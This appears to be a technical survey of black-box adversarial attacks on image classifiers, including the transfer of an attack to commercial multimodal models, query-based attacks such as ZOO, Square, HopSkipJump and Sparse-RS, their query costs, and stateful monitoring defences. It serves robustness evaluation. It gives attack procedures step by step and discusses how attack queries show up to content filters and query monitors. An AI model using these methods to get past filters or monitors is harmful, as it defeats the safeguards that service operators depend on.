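| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

On earlier model versions, IAU-FOA succeeded on 67.2% of pairs for GPT-5.4, 69.6% for GPT-5.5, 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its success rate was lower on the newer GPT and Claude models but slightly higher on the newer Gemini model.

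The August results are the fairer test because Jia and colleagues had chosen some of the attack's settings by comparing success rates on six earlier commercial models. The figures for those models therefore benefited from feedback that an attacker without query access would not have. The success criterion is looser than in targeted classification, because the description only has to share the target's main subject, not match one of 1,000 labels. Even so, the effect is large, and simple image processing did not remove it. In a smaller test on the six earlier models, JPEG compression reduced average success from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%.

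### Why perturbations transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks trained on the same task behaving almost linearly and learning similar weights, so that their gradients should point in similar directions. Papernot and colleagues found correlated gradients between their surrogates and targets on small images, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles on ImageNet. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still links transfer to alignment with the weights and to the complexity of the models.

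Nearly perpendicular gradients don't rule out a weaker form of this explanation. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003. A similarity of 0.03 would still look like a right angle, but it would be about ten times larger than for random directions. Over so many values, that could be enough to matter.

Liu and colleagues point instead to decision boundaries, which lay in similar places across their networks even though the gradients differed. If so, minimal perturbations should transfer poorly and larger ones well, which fits the MNIST results.

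On the fragile-features account of Ilyas and colleagues, the boundaries might be similar because networks trained on similar data learn the same useful but fragile patterns. If so, transfer should depend more on shared data than on shared architecture. The evidence is mixed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found a strong association with shared pretraining, the general training a network receives before its final task, but one of the two attacks it compared depended more on a shared architecture. Liu and colleagues found that examples from one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than to a different kind of network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), however, found strong transfer within several families, such as from a small vision transformer to a larger one.

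*Defense That Attacks* also found that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable examples than ordinary ones. It attributes this to their reliance on more meaningful parts of the image, which other networks also use. The finding suggests that shared fragile features don't fully explain transfer, since adversarial training discourages a network from using them.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes what a network computes from how it represents it. Suppose one network turns an image into internal features h and gives the score w·h. A second network rotates both the features and the weights by the same rotation Q. Its score, (Qw)·(Qh), is identical for every image, so any change to the pixels transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds w directly to the internal features, the first score rises by ‖w‖², but the second rises by only ‖w‖² cos θ, where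 θ is the angle between w and Qw. In a space with many dimensions, cos θ is usually close to zero. The paper found the same contrast in real image classifiers. This account predicts that a good surrogate responds to images as the target does, whatever its internal design.

In all these explanations, transfer depends on both the surrogate and the target. A low transfer rate may mean only that the surrogate is a poor match for the target, according to the deepfake study. If an attack succeeds on its surrogate but on none of the targets, the evaluator should try surrogates with different architectures and pretraining before drawing conclusions about robustness.

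## Attacking by asking the model: scores and bare labels

An attacker who can send images to the target model doesn't need a surrogate that resembles it, because the target's answers show which changes help. The number of queries the attack needs depends mostly on what each answer contains.

### One pixel value at a time: ZOO

With scores, the most direct approach is to measure the gradient. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

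∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image with a 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per value. A 299×299 colour photograph has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. Backpropagation gives the same information in two passes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, avoided computing full gradients. Their attack, short for "zeroth order optimization", minimises the Carlini–Wagner objective but updates only 128 randomly chosen values at each step, which takes 256 queries. As the target returns probabilities and not logits, they replaced each logit with the logarithm of the probability. This loses nothing, because the softmax divides every class by the same sum:

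log pᵢ − log pₜ = zᵢ − zₜ

The attack therefore recovers the gap between logits exactly, unless the service rounds its probabilities.

For large photographs, ZOO also reduces the number of values to search by optimising a perturbation of only 32×32 pixels (3,072 values) and enlarging it to fit the photograph. On difficult images, it later increases the resolution to 64×64 and then 128×128 pixels, and samples most often in the regions where the perturbation has changed most.

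On CIFAR-10, untargeted ZOO made the network misclassify every image with a mean ℓ2 change of 0.200, close to the 0.180 that Carlini and Wagner's attack achieved with full access to the network. On Inception v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs with a mean change of 1.20, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% with a mean change of 0.37. ZOO could use up to 384,000 queries on each photograph. In a deliberately hard targeted test, it took about 3.9 million queries to make the network label a bagel as a grand piano.

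The main setting is h, which Chen and colleagues fixed at 0.0001. A large h gives a less accurate slope, but a small h can produce differences too small to show up in the returned scores. If many differences are exactly zero, the service is probably rounding its scores, and the attack's failure is not evidence that the model is robust.

### Averaging random directions: NES

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixel values at once. Their method uses natural evolution strategies, or NES, to estimate the gradient of the target class's probability P:

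ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random Gaussian direction, σ sets how far to move along it, and n directions take 2n queries. Each difference measures the slope along one direction. The sum gives the most weight to directions with steep slopes and reverses those that lower the probability. Averaging over many directions cancels the random parts and leaves the gradient. The attacker then runs PGD with ĝ in place of the true gradient.

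A single estimate of the gradient is inaccurate. With n random directions in d dimensions, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about √(n/d). For 50 directions on a 299×299 photograph, that is 0.014, only about seven times the typical similarity for a random guess. But errors in successive estimates tend to cancel. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, 5,775 directions would give a similarity of about 0.15.

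That many directions take 11,550 queries, which was the median for a targeted attack on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05. The attack reached the chosen class on 99.2% of 1,000 images. The same paper also tested services that reveal less:

| What the target returns | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
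| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row covers only 100 images. In the two restricted settings, the attack starts from an image of the target class, which the model already ranks first. It then alternates between moving closer to the original image and raising the target class's score. When the model returns no probabilities, the attack submits many noisy copies of the current image and uses the share that keep the target label as a substitute score. Most of the extra queries come from this step, because each approximate score requires many of them.

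### Starting from a better guess: Bandits

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved that NES is nearly the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They then pointed out that attackers do know something about it, because the gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, so averaging the gradient over small square tiles changes it little.

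Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the action they chose. It keeps a running guess v of the gradient and improves it as follows:

1. Take a step on the image along v and project the result onto the budget.
2. Draw a random direction u.
3. Use two queries to compare the loss after a small move along v + ηu with the loss after a small move along v − ηu, where η is a small constant.
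4. Shift v towards the better of the two, in proportion to the difference, and return to stage 1.

The attack carries v over from step to step to use the similarity over time. It stores one value per tile to use the similarity between neighbouring pixels. With tiles of 6×6 pixels, for example, it has only 1/36 as many values to estimate.

The next table gives untargeted results on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries per image. The means cover only successful attacks.

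| Attack | ℓ∞: success | Mean queries | ℓ2: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, similarity over time only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, both kinds | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

A fairer comparison covers only the images where NES succeeded. On these, the attack in the middle row needed 1,214 queries under ℓ∞. Full Bandits needed 703 under ℓ∞ and 999 under ℓ2, which is 2.5 and 2.9 times fewer than NES. (The paper's text puts the ℓ2 saving at five times, which its own table does not support.)

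Ilyas and colleagues also tested how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. They kept a random 20% of the true gradient's signs and set the rest at random, so about 60% were right. A single FGSM step with these signs at ε = 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. If a direction this rough is enough, an attacker may not need to estimate the gradient at all.

### Keeping whatever helps: SimBA

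Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the search to a few lines of code. Their attack, SimBA, works through a fixed set of directions in random order:

1. Pick a direction q that the attack has not used yet.
2. Add a small step along q. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise subtract the step instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.
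4. If neither helps, skip q. Continue until the model is wrong.

All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so no step cancels an earlier one. After T steps of size s, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most s√T. With s = 0.2, as in the ImageNet tests, 400 steps give a length of at most 4. A larger step reduces the number of queries but makes the perturbation grow faster.

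In the basic version, each direction is a single colour value of one pixel. A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, and starts with the lowest frequencies. On a ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a wave lowered the correct class's probability 98% of the time, while changing a single colour value did so 73% of the time.

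SimBA fooled the ResNet-50 on 98.6% of images, with a mean of 1,665 queries and a mean ℓ2 change of 3.98. SimBA-DCT succeeded on 97.8%, with a mean of 1,283 queries and a mean change of 3.06. Using low frequencies speeds up most attacks but fails on some images. In targeted tests, SimBA-DCT had failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while plain SimBA succeeded on every image.

Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores for only some of its labels. After 5,000 queries per image, the attack had removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 photographs.

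*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still calls SimBA a strong baseline, but choosing better directions may not improve it much. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) mainly uses surrogates to suggest directions, and it also built a fixed set of directions from the main patterns in networks' gradients. That set did only about as well as the low-frequency waves.

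### The Square Attack

SimBA makes small changes and never revisits a direction, so it cannot undo a poor step. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, kept the rule of accepting only improvements but made each change as large as the budget allows. Under ℓ∞, their attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
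2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square.
3. Clip the result to the valid pixel range and submit it.
4. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new square. Otherwise restore what was there.
5. Stop if the margin is negative. If not, return to stage 2, shrinking the square on a fixed schedule.

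The square first covers a fraction p of the image, usually 5%, which makes it 50 pixels wide on a 224×224 photograph. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, which leaves a square three pixels wide. It finds the rough pattern quickly with large squares, then refines it with small ones.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. Suppose a filter covers 3×3 pixels and the attacker may change 16. A 4×4 square fills the filter's patch at four positions, but a 2×8 strip never fills it. Tests on a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 support this argument. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random signs, took a mean of 401 queries. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced this to 153, and also using one sign per colour channel reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise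 instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so at least half the successful attacks needed only the stripes.

The ℓ2 version has to share out a fixed total. It picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and spends the freed budget on a stronger pattern in the other. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on the same ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and at most 10,000 queries:

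| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 93.2% | 939 | 392 |
| SimBA-DCT | 87.3% | 582 | 467 |
| Square Attack | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |

On images where all three attacks succeeded, SimBA-DCT needed a mean of 563 queries and the Square Attack needed 287. SimBA-DCT's success rate is about ten percentage points below the 97.8% that Guo and colleagues reported. Much of that gap probably comes from the fixed budget of 5, since their test had no such limit.

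AutoAttack includes the Square Attack because it uses no gradients and so can succeed against networks that resist PGD. On Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, one run of the Square Attack left 16.7% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2, compared with 59.8% for PGD with 100 starts. FAB also did far better than PGD on this network. The black-box attacks SimBA and Bandits left 87.6% and 80.1%, so being black-box is not enough for an attack to succeed where gradients are misleading.

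It is the best default when the target returns scores, but robust networks can require far more queries than the table shows. Under ℓ∞ at ε = 0.3, it reduced the same MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25%, almost matching the best white-box result of 88.13%. That took up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of up to 20,000 each.

The fraction p also needs tuning on defended models. Andriushchenko and colleagues raised it to 0.8 for that test. If the success rate is still climbing when the queries run out, the attack needs a higher query limit. The shrinking schedule stretches with the limit, so the first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run differ from a run planned for 1,000.

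### Walking along the boundary with labels only

None of these searches can start when the target returns only a label, because small changes to the original image almost never change the label. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original.

The first such attack to work on large photographs was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*:

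1. Start from random noise that the model does not assign to the original class. For a targeted attack, start from any image of the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
3. If the model is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model is still wrong, or return to the previous one if it isn't. Repeat from stage 2.

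The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long to treat the boundary as flat, so the attack shortens them; it lengthens them if half or more do. The inward steps have to shrink as the image approaches the original, and the attack has converged when they are almost zero.

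With enough queries, an attack that sees only labels can find changes about as small as those found with gradients. On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median ℓ2 change works out at about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini–Wagner at its default settings. On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack, 1.3 compared with 1.7. Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities respectively.

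The drawback is the number of queries. Guo and colleagues listed three label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 beside their own, using figures from other researchers for the Boundary Attack and Opt-attack:

| Attack | Target returns | Mean queries | Mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| Opt-attack | label | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | label | 30,000 | 6.34 |
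| SimBA | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 |

Opt-attack searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and the low-frequency version limits the random steps to smooth patterns. The mean of 5.98 for the Boundary Attack is about fifty times the median that Brendel and colleagues found on the same architecture. The two figures are based on different images and use different summary statistics, and probably different stopping points and pixel scales. A distance reported for a label-only attack therefore means little without the number of queries.

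### Estimating the boundary's direction: HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that lands on the wrong side, although each one shows something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those answers as well:

1. Start from a misclassified image, as in the Boundary Attack.
2. Bisect the line between this image and the original. Submit the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
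3. At the boundary, submit B copies of the image with small random changes. Score each answer φ as +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right.
4. Average the directions of these changes, each multiplied by its score. This estimates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
5. Step in that direction, shortening the step until the model misclassifies the result. Then return to stage 2.

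With u_b for the random directions and r for the size of the small changes, the estimate at the boundary point x is

v = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x + r·u_b) u_b

Suppose an image has only two values and the true normal is (1, 0). A change along (0.8, 0.6) makes the model wrong, so the attack keeps that direction. A change along (−0.6, 0.8) leaves the model's answer right, so the attack reverses the direction to (0.6, −0.8). After two queries, the average direction is (0.7, −0.1), close to the true normal. A real image has many thousands of values, so B has to be much larger.

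The estimate works only near the boundary. Further away, every answer is the same and the average is noise, so the attack bisects again after each step. The changes must also be small enough for the boundary to look flat, and Chen and colleagues recommend making r inversely proportional to the number of pixel values. For ℓ∞ distances, the attack steps along the sign of v and clips each value, much as PGD does.

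Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks. It can also submit most of its queries in batches, which saves time. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, also reports that HopSkipJump achieves a smaller median distance and a higher success rate than the Boundary Attack and Opt-attack. On defended MNIST models, it outperformed both with the same number of queries.

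A label-only attack can stop at any time and still return a misclassified image, so a 100% success rate does not measure how well it worked. A poor attack returns images that are farther from the originals than necessary, so an evaluator should record the median distance at several points, such as after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries. If the last two medians differ noticeably, the search has not finished and the model may be less robust than the final distance suggests.

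*ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries used for bisection. It compares two directions by testing both at the same distance, instead of finding the boundary along each. If only one fools the model, that direction is better. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) used ADBA and another recent attack, TtBA, as the two query-based tests in *OTI*. Both attacks are therefore in current use, but this does not rank them against HopSkipJump or each other.

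Liang and colleagues also found that images with small objects or weak texture are easier to attack. Equally good attacks may therefore have different query counts if they are tested on different sets of images.

### What a query really costs

For someone testing their own model, a query is one forward pass, and 10,000 queries may take only minutes. An attacker on a commercial service has to pay for queries and stay within rate limits. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond the first 2,500. At that rate, the median targeted NES attack would cost about $22 per image if the service returned all the scores, but nearly $6,500 if it returned only labels. Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so the 2.7 million queries of the label-only attack would take 25 hours.

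A total query count also doesn't show that some queries are far more likely than others to attract attention. Suppose the target is a filter that blocks prohibited images, so every query it classifies correctly is a blocked upload. In an untargeted attack with SimBA or the Square Attack, the filter blocks every query before the last. HopSkipJump makes most of its queries close to the decision boundary, where the filter should block only about half. Two attacks with the same total can therefore produce very different numbers of blocked uploads, so an evaluator of such a system should report blocked queries separately.

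The queries are also unusually similar. In an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, no pixel value can differ by more than 0.1 between any two submitted images. The HopSkipJump paper notes that a service might treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud, which would stop attacks that need many queries.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) develops this idea into a defence that examines the sequence of queries, not just individual images. It reports that the defence effectively prevented the black-box attacks of the time. Those attacks did not account for monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who expect it. The paper also predates the Square Attack, which often needs far fewer queries and so gives a monitor less data to examine.

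Monitoring can let defenders notice an attack before it succeeds and block whoever is responsible, which a robust model alone cannot do. But the service has to store and compare past queries, and it may raise false alarms over harmless near-duplicates such as successive frames of a video. Monitoring also doesn't make the model any harder to fool. Evaluations should therefore measure robust accuracy with monitoring switched off, and report the detection rate and the number of false alarms beside it.

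## Changing only a few pixels without gradients

The Square Attack and most other query-based attacks change nearly every pixel by a small amount. A query-based sparse attack has to find both which pixels to change and what colours to give them, using only the model's outputs. This search is easiest to understand when the attacker may change only one pixel.

### One pixel: a search by evolution

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, described each possible attack with five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. They searched for the best five with differential evolution, a method that improves a whole population of candidates at once:

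1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each candidate, pick three members of the population at random, a, b and c, and create a child, a + 0.5(b − c).
3. Submit the image with the child's pixel changed and read the class probabilities.
4. Replace the parent if the child does better. In a targeted attack, better means a higher probability for the target class. In an untargeted one, it means a lower probability for the correct class.
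5. Repeat for up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

If a, b and c are in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child is in column 13. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences between them shrink and so do the steps. The printed formula adds b and c instead of subtracting c from b, which would put the child in column 27 and soon push candidates off the image.

The attack's success on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on which images Su and colleagues used. The Kaggle competition's version of the test set includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images, and their results on it include images that the networks already misclassified. On the original test set, they attacked only correctly classified images.

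| Network | Kaggle images: success | Mean queries | Original test set: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 16,000 | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 12,400 | 35.2% |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 20,000 | 31.4% |

The right-hand column is the better estimate of how often one pixel is enough. Even the Kaggle figures understate the queries for an untargeted attack, because Su and colleagues ran a separate targeted attack for each of the nine wrong classes and counted a success if any worked.

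On ImageNet photographs of 227×227 pixels, the attack fooled AlexNet 16.04% of the time, using a mean of 25,600 queries. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of one of these photographs, which has 50 times as many positions to search. AlexNet was also an easy target, as it classified only 57.26% of unaltered images correctly. Its average confidence in the wrong class was only 22.91%.

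One-pixel results also don't reliably predict other kinds of robustness. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network may be vulnerable to the usual attacks but not to the one-pixel attack, or the reverse.

### Ranking every single-pixel change: CornerSearch

A CIFAR-10 image is small enough to test one-pixel changes systematically. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) limited the colours to the eight corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each 0 or 1, and so called their attack CornerSearch. With 1,024 pixels, there are 8,192 changes to try, fewer than the mean number of queries in any row of the table above.

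If no single change works, CornerSearch combines several:

1. For each wrong class, rank the single changes by how far they raise that class's logit relative to the correct one. Make one more ranking for any wrong class.
2. Take the N best changes in a ranking and draw k of them at random, favouring those near the top. The change in position i has a probability of (2N − 2i + 1)/N².
3. Apply all k changes to the original image and submit it.
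4. Try many combinations from every ranking. If none works, increase k by one.

With N = 100, each draw picks the top-ranked change with a probability of 1.99% and the last with a probability of 0.01%. The combinations are independent, so an evaluator can run them in large batches, and a poor early choice doesn't restrict later ones. But the attack doesn't use the results of earlier combinations to choose new ones, and it relies on changes that work well alone also working well together.

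On a Network in Network classifier for CIFAR-10, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.56% of images and changed a median of two pixels. The white-box attacks changed more, with medians of 11 pixels for Carlini–Wagner, 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA.

CornerSearch's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. With Croce and Hein's settings, each value of k takes up to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10. On a 224×224 photograph, ranking the single-pixel changes alone takes 401,408 queries. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels, versus 101 for SparseFool, but it took about 55 times as long and failed on 6.74% of images.

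Croce and Hein also compared CornerSearch with PGD0 on networks with different training. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Training of the network | MNIST, 15 pixels: PGD0 | CornerSearch | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels: PGD0 | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 60.0% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 34.0% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
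| Against PGD0 | 74.6% | 39.8% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network looks fairly robust under PGD0 but has no robustness under CornerSearch. On two other MNIST networks PGD0 was the stronger attack, so neither attack is safe to use alone. One-pixel attacks can do little to some defended models, as the last row shows. On the CIFAR-10 network, 46.0% of images survived CornerSearch, which tries every extreme colour at every pixel before it combines changes, so no such single-pixel change fooled the network on those images.

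### Swapping pixels at random: Sparse-RS

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) dropped the ranking stage. The attack starts with k random pixels in random corner colours, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others, keeping a swap only if the margin falls.

Suppose k = 4 on a CIFAR-10 image. The attack has coloured pixel A red, B white, C blue and D green, and the margin is 1.8. One iteration goes as follows:

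1. Pick one of the four at random, say B, and restore its original colour.
2. Pick a new pixel, E, from the 1,020 outside the current set, and give it a random corner colour, say yellow.
3. Submit the image with A, C, D and E changed.
4. If the margin is now 1.3, keep the new set. If it is 2.0, return to A, B, C and D.

This takes one query. The attack never recolours a pixel it keeps, so if B was in a good place but had the wrong colour, the search has to drop it and draw it again later.

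With four pixels, the attack always swaps one at a time. Larger sets start with larger swaps. At the usual setting, α = 0.3, the attack on a set of 150 pixels begins by swapping about 22 at a time and ends by swapping two. Croce and colleagues found that values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 worked about equally well. Using small swaps throughout took more queries, and using large swaps throughout lowered the success rate.

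The next table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each network misclassified after an untargeted attack, including those it misclassified before the attack. CornerSearch used 600,000 queries and Sparse-RS used at most 10,000.

| Attack | Access | May change | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | gradients | 50 pixels | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | scores | 50 pixels | 82.0% | 72.0% |
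| Sparse-RS | scores | 50 pixels | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| FMN | gradients | 50 colour values | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| PDPGD | gradients | 50 colour values | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 50 colour values | 92.8% | 88.8% |

Sparse-RS could use more computation on difficult images than the other attacks, since PGD0 ran for 2,000 steps, or about 4,000 passes, and FMN and PDPGD ran for half as many. Its query counts for whole pixels show that it rarely needed that much. The success rates here cover only images that the network originally classified correctly.

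| Goal | Pixels | Query limit | VGG-16: success | Median queries | ResNet-50: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 50 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 88 | 94.6% | 150 |
| Any wrong class | 150 | 10,000 | 100% | 25 | 100% | 49 |
| One chosen class | 150 | 100,000 | 98.2% | 4,914 | 95.6% | 6,960 |

The gradient-based attack PDPGD did better than Sparse-RS in one of these settings. When the attacks had to make the ResNet-50 predict a chosen class by changing 150 colour values, PDPGD succeeded on 94.2% of images and Sparse-RS on 80.0%.

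### Why random search can beat gradients

Random search can do better than gradient-based attacks even though it uses less information. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the ℓ0 budget, which suits methods that jump between sets of pixels better than methods that move continuously. A sparse attack also usually pushes a pixel to an extreme colour, and random search measures the effect of that full change, whereas the gradient describes the effect of a very small one.

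Their results for other shapes support this explanation. They also attacked VGG-16 with a 20×20 patch that could go anywhere on the image, and with a frame two pixels wide around the edge. (The first row below also counts images misclassified before the attack, so only comparisons within a row are fair.)

| What the attack may change | Gradient attack | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Any 50 pixels | 87.0% | 98.2% |
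| One 20×20 patch | 98.3% | 87.8% |
| A fixed frame | 100% | 90.2% |

Random search outperformed the gradient attack only when the attack had to choose each pixel separately. With a frame, the pixel positions are fixed and the attack chooses only their colours. The gradient attack never failed in that setting.

Gradient-based attacks also have an advantage when the size of each change is limited. When Croce and Hein gave each pixel its own limit based on the texture around it, the PGD version of their attack was stronger than the CornerSearch version on all ten networks they tested. This is partly because PGD changes as many pixels as it is allowed to, while CornerSearch often changes fewer.

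A calculation for linear classifiers shows why the random search needs so few queries. Suppose an image has d values that are each on or off, and the attacker may flip k of them. Measuring the effect of each flip takes about d queries and reveals the best k. If the attacker is content with any k flips from among the best m, swapping one at a time takes an expected

(d − k) · k · Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)) queries, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

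A 224×224 color photograph has d = 150,528 values. For k = 150, random search takes about 8,400 queries to find flips that are all in the best tenth. Finding exactly the best 150 would take about 37 million, far more than measuring every flip. Random search is therefore efficient only because an attack can succeed without the best pixels. These numbers are only a rough guide because deep networks aren't linear.

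### When the model returns only labels

Sparse-RS needs scores to tell whether a swap has helped. An attacker who sees only labels again starts from a misclassified image, but now tries to restore as many original pixels as possible. The earlier Pointwise attack does this greedily. At one pixel per query, it would take 50,176 queries to sweep once through a 224×224 photograph.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, restore many pixels at once. Their attack, SparseEvo, combines the original with a starting image from another class. A candidate is a list with one bit per pixel: 1 takes the pixel from the starting image, and 0 keeps the original. The search then works as follows:

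1. Create a population of such lists.
2. Combine the best list with two others chosen at random.
3. Switch a random fraction of the 1s in the result to 0, which restores those pixels.
4. Submit the corresponding image. If the model still gives the wrong label and the image is closer to the original than the worst candidate's, replace that candidate.

SparseEvo takes colours from the starting image instead of searching for them. This makes the search much smaller, but a poor starting image may lack the colours that would work best.

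Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needs far fewer queries than Pointwise and achieves success rates comparable to PGD0's. In one targeted example, it made an ImageNet model label a traffic light as a street sign by changing 78 pixels, or 0.16% of the image. The example comes from a series with budgets of up to 10,000 queries. As with other label-only attacks, an evaluator should record progress at several query counts, measured here by the number of changed pixels.

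More recent work extends this approach. *RLGPA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to plan how coarse or fine the search should be. *SegPAR* (2026) applies label-only sparse attacks to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, so the attacker has many more outputs to change.

### Learning from earlier queries: BruSLeAttack and after

Sparse-RS discards the result when it rejects a swap. BruSLeAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) is a score-based attack that uses a Bayesian search, so the results of earlier queries influence which pixels it tries next. Vo and colleagues report that it outperforms Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries on ImageNet.

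It has since become a common baseline. *GreedyPixel* (2025) used it as the sparse baseline for a new greedy black-box attack. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested a defence against it, with 10 and 30 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 and 300 on ImageNet, and reported that the defence outperformed other randomised defences. This is weak evidence of robustness because the defence multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, which disturbs the scores that guide the search but leaves the predicted label unchanged. A label-only attack would therefore get the same answers as it would without the defence.

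Another line of work puts gradients back into the search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses the gradient's sign to choose an extreme colour for each new pixel, then accepts or rejects the change based on the loss. It doesn't retry a rejected pixel until it has accepted another change. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as sparse-PGD.

### When to choose a search without gradients

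If the model returns only scores or labels, the only alternative to gradient-free attacks is to transfer an attack from another model. Sparse-RS is a sensible first choice when the model returns scores, because it has one main setting and gives stable results. Over ten runs with 50 pixels, the standard deviation of its success rate was below one percentage point. BruSLeAttack is worth adding when queries are limited, and SparseEvo suits models that return only labels.

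When the attacker has full access to the model, random search matters most against models trained to resist sparse attacks. Zhong and Liu overestimated the robustness of these models when they used sparse-PGD alone. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that Sparse-RS, a random search attack, left between 35% and 61% of images unbroken on such models, so random search may also miss many adversarial examples.

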